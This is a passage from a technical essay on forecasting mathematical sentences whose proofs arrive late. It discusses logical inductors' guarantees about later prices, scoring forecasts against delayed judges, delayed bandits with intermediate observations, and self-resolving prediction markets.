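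A similar difficulty arises if we test calibration by betting against the forecaster. In a version that is not from the papers, a tester starts with one dollar and bets at the announced probabilities, never risking more than they have. If the probabilities are correct and each bet settles before the next one, the chance that the tester's money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. When sentences are drawn at random from a pool, "correct" means, for example, that by the deadline the prover proves 30% of the sentences rated 30%.

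With a deadline of 99 days, the tester needs 100 accounts that each start with one dollar and take turns betting. An average of 20 dollars across the accounts, on a day fixed in advance, is strong evidence against the forecasts. This does not work if the tester can stop at any time, because the first answers may show that related bets in other accounts are about to lose, and the tester could stop before those losses arrive.

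To allow stopping at any time, the tester can require a single account to reach 2,000 dollars. If the forecasts are correct, each account has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing so, and the chance that any of the hundred accounts does is at most 1 in 20. This makes the test slow. If the forecaster always announces 50% and the real share is 60%, an account that bets optimally grows by about 2% per bet. It typically needs about 380 bets to reach 2,000 dollars, which takes more than a century at one bet every 100 days, though one of the hundred accounts may get there sooner by luck.

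## Scoring a forecast against later prices instead of proofs

Setting a deadline changes the question, and skipping questions leaves the slowest ones unanswered. A forecaster can instead keep every question and score today's probability against a partial result or a later price for the same sentence, either of which could arrive before the proof. A partial result links the sentence to others without settling it.

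### Profits from partial results

A trader can profit from a wrong price on $\phi$ without a proof of $\phi$. In the earlier example by Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader spends five dollars on shares of two undecidable sentences, $\phi$ and $\psi$. The shares are worth at least ten dollars once the deductive process outputs "$\phi$ or $\psi$", although the trader will never learn which shares pay out.

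The proof of the disjunction also allows the trader to bet again. A trader who buys a single undecidable sentence has its stake locked up forever, which can stop the count of errors on theorems. A trader who buys both sentences of the disjunction also keeps its shares forever, but the proof raises its worst-case net worth, so it can risk another dollar. Suppose a program writes down a pair of sentences with a provable disjunction each day, and the trader buys one share of each when the two prices add up to less than $1-e$. The argument for theorems then gives the same limit of $6\cdot2^k/e$ purchases. (This application is not in the paper.) Each round lasts only until the deductive process proves the disjunction. For "Peano arithmetic is consistent" and its negation, the trader doesn't have to wait, because propositional logic already rules out worlds in which both are false.

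Such results constrain only combinations of prices. If exactly one of $\phi$ and $\psi$ is true, prices of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy the constraint, but so do 0.01 and 0.99.

Other partial results give no guaranteed profit. Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some fixed bound, and Garrabrant and colleagues write that this tempted them to raise their probability for the twin prime conjecture. But the theorem doesn't rule out worlds in which the conjecture is false, so a trader who already owned shares in the conjecture could profit from the news only by selling them at a higher price.

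### What logical inductors guarantee about later prices

Several theorems by Garrabrant and colleagues relate a logical inductor's price on day $n$ to its later prices. They apply to sentences $\phi_1,\phi_2,\ldots$ that a program can write down in polynomial time, where $\phi_n$ is the sentence to forecast on day $n$.

Preemptive learning compares today's price with the highest price that the sentence will have from today on. If $h_n$ is the highest price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ or later, then

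$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}h_n=\liminf_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n).$$

The lower limit, $\liminf$, is the lowest level that a sequence keeps coming close to, no matter how far along we look. So if every sentence reaches a price of 60 cents at some point, its price on day $n$ can be noticeably below 60 cents on only finitely many days. A mirror-image formula covers the lowest later price. Suppose each sentence about an Ackermann digit of pi has a price of 10 cents at some time before the deductive process computes the digit. Then its highest later price is at least 10 cents and its lowest is at most 10 cents, so the price on day $n$ approaches 10 cents.

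Persistence of knowledge starts from the final price $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi_n)$, to which the price of $\phi_n$ converges. If these final prices approach a pattern $p_n$ that a program can compute in polynomial time, then

$$\sup_{m\ge n}\bigl|\mathbb{P}_m(\phi_n)-p_n\bigr|\to0.$$

For large $n$, the price of $\phi_n$ is therefore close to its final value from day $n$ onward. For a sequence of theorems, the pattern is $p_n=1$. The result does not cover the Ackermann digits, because no known fast program predicts the order of the 0s and 1s in their final prices.

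The self-trust results compare today's price with today's expectation of a later price. A logical inductor has such expectations because it also prices sentences about itself, such as "the price of $\phi_n$ on day $f(n)$ will be above 30 cents". For any deferral function $f$,

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)-\mathbb{E}_n\bigl[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\bigr]\to0,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the expectation according to the prices of day $n$. The actual later price can still be far from today's. A sentence about a digit may cost 10 cents today and end up at 0 or at a dollar.

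A related theorem is, roughly, that today's probability for $\phi_n$, conditional on its later price being above $p$, is at least $p$. Self-referential sentences complicate this. Let $\phi_n$ be "The price of this sentence on day $f(n)$ will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so today's probability under that condition should be close to 0. The theorem avoids the contradiction by using a condition that takes effect gradually as the later price rises above $p$.

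None of these theorems gives a date, because each establishes only that a difference goes to zero or that two limits agree. Self-trust also applies only to a later day that the forecaster can compute, so it does not cover the final price. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asks whether some logical inductor's prices always approach its own expectations of the final prices, and shows how this can fail. He modifies LIA so that all prices drop to 0 forever if the deductive process ever produces a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the drop never happens, but the modification lets Peano arithmetic prove that every price converges.

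The price of a sentence that is true by logic alone converges to 1. But its final price would be 0 if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, so its expected final price equals the probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which stays below 1 even in the limit. Garrabrant left open whether another construction would avoid this problem. A commenter proposed a proof but later marked one of its steps as false.

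### A target that arrives after $d$ days

If each forecast is scored against the price $d$ days later, the delay is constant. On day $n$ the forecaster announces a probability for $\phi_n$, and on day $n+d$ it announces a new probability for the same sentence, which is the target for the first. This target arrives on time even if $\phi_n$ is undecidable. Defensive forecasting still works, because its proof uses only the fact that outcomes lie between 0 and 1. The error per forecast is therefore at most $\sqrt{(d+1)/n}$, as for any constant delay.

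LIA's prices satisfy a similar bound on their own. Neither bound is in the papers, but this one follows from the profit cap. Let a trader start with one dollar, buy $\eta$ shares for every dollar it has, sell them $d$ days later, and start again with a new sentence. If it buys on days $s_1,s_2,\ldots$, the calculation for the digits of pi gives

$$\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\bigl(\mathbb{P}_{s_i+d}(\phi_{s_i})-\mathbb{P}_{s_i}(\phi_{s_i})\bigr)\le\eta+\frac{\ln(1+6\cdot2^k)}{\eta\,r}$$

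after $r$ rounds, with the later price in place of the truth value. For $k=10$ and $\eta=0.03$, prices rise by at most 0.059 on average over 10,000 rounds. Each round lasts exactly $d$ days, so with a lag of 99 days this takes 990,000 days, however long the proofs are. A trader who sells first and buys back later gives the same limit on average falls.

This is an explicit rate in days, but a weak one. It limits only the average change, so large rises and falls can cancel out. It also applies only from day $k$ onward, which is astronomically late for most traders.

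### What a good score leaves out

A forecaster who gives every sentence a probability of 0.5 every day has no error when scored against its own later prices, because its prices never change. But its forecasts contain no information about which sentences are true.

Traders in a logical inductor do exploit such prices, sometimes long before a proof settles the sentence. For example, ten sentences could each give a different value, from 0 to 9, for the same distant digit of pi. If each is priced at 50 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for five dollars in total. Without computing the digit, the deductive process can show that at most one of the sentences is true. The trader then owes at most one dollar and is at least four dollars ahead.

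But a constant forecast can also satisfy this constraint. If the forecaster always gives a probability of 1 to the digit 3 and 0 to the others, the prices add up to 1 and never change. A trader can make a guaranteed profit only after the deductive process rules out the digit 3, which may take as long as computing the digit. If a sentence is undecidable, a price of 0.5 for it and for its negation may never give any trader a guaranteed profit.

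In general, closeness to a later price limits the distance to the truth only if the later price is itself close to the truth. Let $v$ be the average distance between the later prices and the truth values. The average forecast then differs from the share of true sentences by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+1}{n}}+v,$$

and only the first term shrinks as the forecaster makes more forecasts. If a theorem has a price of 0.52 today and 0.55 in 99 days, today's forecast misses its target by 0.03 and the truth by 0.48.

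Forecasting the truth through a chain of short lags gives a worse bound than forecasting it directly. Suppose every sentence settles within 9,900 days, and forecasters predict each price from the price 99 days earlier, in 100 steps that end with the truth value. After a million sentences, the average error in each step is at most 0.01, but the errors of the 100 steps can add up to 1. Forecasting the truth value directly, with a delay of 9,900 days, gives a bound of 0.1.

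Scoring a forecaster against its own later prices also rewards it for ignoring evidence. Suppose its price for a sentence is 0.3 today, and a partial result 50 days from now justifies 0.8. Changing the price to 0.8 would give today's forecast a squared error of 0.25, while keeping it at 0.3 would give an error of zero.

A separate judge removes this incentive. The judge could be another forecaster with more computing time or a larger set of theorems, as long as its score does not depend on agreeing with the original forecaster. The same bound holds because defensive forecasting works for any targets between 0 and 1, but $v$ is now the judge's average error. The original forecaster still has to find out how much the judge's prices reveal about the truth.

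### Learning what an early sign is worth

Bandit research has a version of this problem in which the learner sees an early sign of each result, such as a click on an advertisement before a purchase. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, call this sign a state. In each round, the learner chooses one of $K$ actions and immediately sees one of $S$ states. The loss depends on the state and arrives $d$ rounds later. If each state's losses come from a fixed distribution, the best possible regret over $T$ rounds is, apart from logarithmic factors, of order

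$$\sqrt{(K+\min\{S,d\})\,T}.$$

If an adversary can change the loss that follows each state, the order is $\sqrt{(K+d)T}$, the same as without early signs. With 4 actions, 3 states, a delay of 100 and 10,000 rounds, the two expressions are about 260 and 1,020.

Early signs therefore improve the worst-case rate only if their link to the final result is stable and there are fewer states than rounds of delay. The link between actions and states may change. In an example from Vernade, György and Mann's *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020), a change in a book's popularity affects how often people download it, but the chance that someone who downloads it will read it stays the same.

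For each state, the algorithm of Esposito and colleagues waits for the actual losses until it has at least $d$ of them. From then on, it uses an estimate of the state's average loss as soon as the state appears. With a fixed delay, the waits add up to at most $2Sd^2$ rounds. In the example above, that is 60,000, compared with a million if the learner waits for every loss. In simulations with 4 actions and 3 states, the algorithm had much lower regret than a method that ignores the states, but it did worse with 14 states and a delay of only 4.

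For a forecaster, the state could be the judge's price after 99 days, rounded to the nearest tenth. The match is inexact because a forecaster's loss also depends on the probability it announced. If 74% of the settled sentences that the judge priced at about 0.8 were true, the forecaster can use 0.74 as the target for new sentences with that price. This fails if the share of true sentences changes over time. It also fails if true sentences settle sooner than false ones, because 74% is then too high for all the sentences at that price, settled and unsettled.

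The forecaster also needs enough proofs to estimate these shares. When delays vary, the algorithm uses a state's average only once it has at least as many losses for that state as are still outstanding across all states. On day 10,000 of the pi task, the forecaster has ten answers and is waiting for 9,990, so the algorithm would not yet use any averages.

### Markets that settle on their own last price

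Prediction markets face the same problem when an outcome is late or impossible to observe. In a 2019 case, researchers ran a market on whether scientific results would replicate. The replications took much longer than expected, so the researchers paid the traders according to the final prices. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that this accuracy is not evidence for settling markets on their own prices, because the traders had expected to be paid on the real outcomes. According to the review, if traders know from the start that only the final price counts, the market is a bubble without a fundamental value.

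A market designed for unverifiable questions tries to make the final price a good substitute for the truth. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, agents arrive one at a time, see all earlier predictions and announce a probability. After each announcement, the market closes with a fixed small probability. The last $k$ agents receive a flat fee. An earlier agent who changed the probability from $q'$ to $q$ receives

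$$r\ln\frac{q}{q'}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q'},$$

where $r$ is the last agent's probability. The last agent acts as the judge, since that agent has seen the most information.

Rewarding agents for agreeing with the judge gives them a reason to mislead it. In an invented example, an agent who moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.08 if the judge also says 0.7, but 0.25 if the judge says 0.9. An agent may therefore exaggerate to make the judge more certain. Hiding the agent's prediction from the judge doesn't solve the problem alone. The judge then lacks the agent's private information, so the agent does better by moving its prediction toward what people believed at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues also consider two separate markets that judge each other, but each price then reflects only half of the information.

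Their solution is to give the judge enough information that the agent does not have. Suppose each agent has a private signal that is right 80% of the time. By their formula, the gap between what an agent believes and what it expects the judge to say is at most $0.94\cdot0.8^k$, where $k$ is the number of additional signals the judge has. This bound falls below 0.01 at $k=21$. If the signals are right only 60% of the time, the judge needs 149 additional signals.

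With enough additional signals, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent expects to gain by lying if all the others are honest. There are other equilibria, such as all agents repeating the same number, in which case nobody can tell what they believe, just as with the forecaster who always says 0.5. But agents who repeat the same number don't improve on the previous prediction, so the scoring rule pays them nothing, whereas honest agents expect to earn something.

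The result assumes that the agents are rational and risk-neutral, share the same prior probabilities, and know all this about each other. Each signal must lead to a different belief and carry a minimum amount of information, without making any agent almost certain. The signals must be independent of each other given the true answer. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments and describe empirical tests as the most important next step.

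Mathematical forecasts conflict with two of these assumptions. An agent whose prior obeys the laws of probability gives every theorem a probability of 1, so it has nothing to learn from the other agents. Drawing the sentence at random from a pool would avoid this, because the agents could then be uncertain which sentence they have. Independence is harder to achieve. A forecaster's later price comes from the same program and mostly the same theorems as its earlier one, and separate provers tend to fail on the same hard sentences. If 21 later judges all run the same program on the same theorems, they add only one signal in total.
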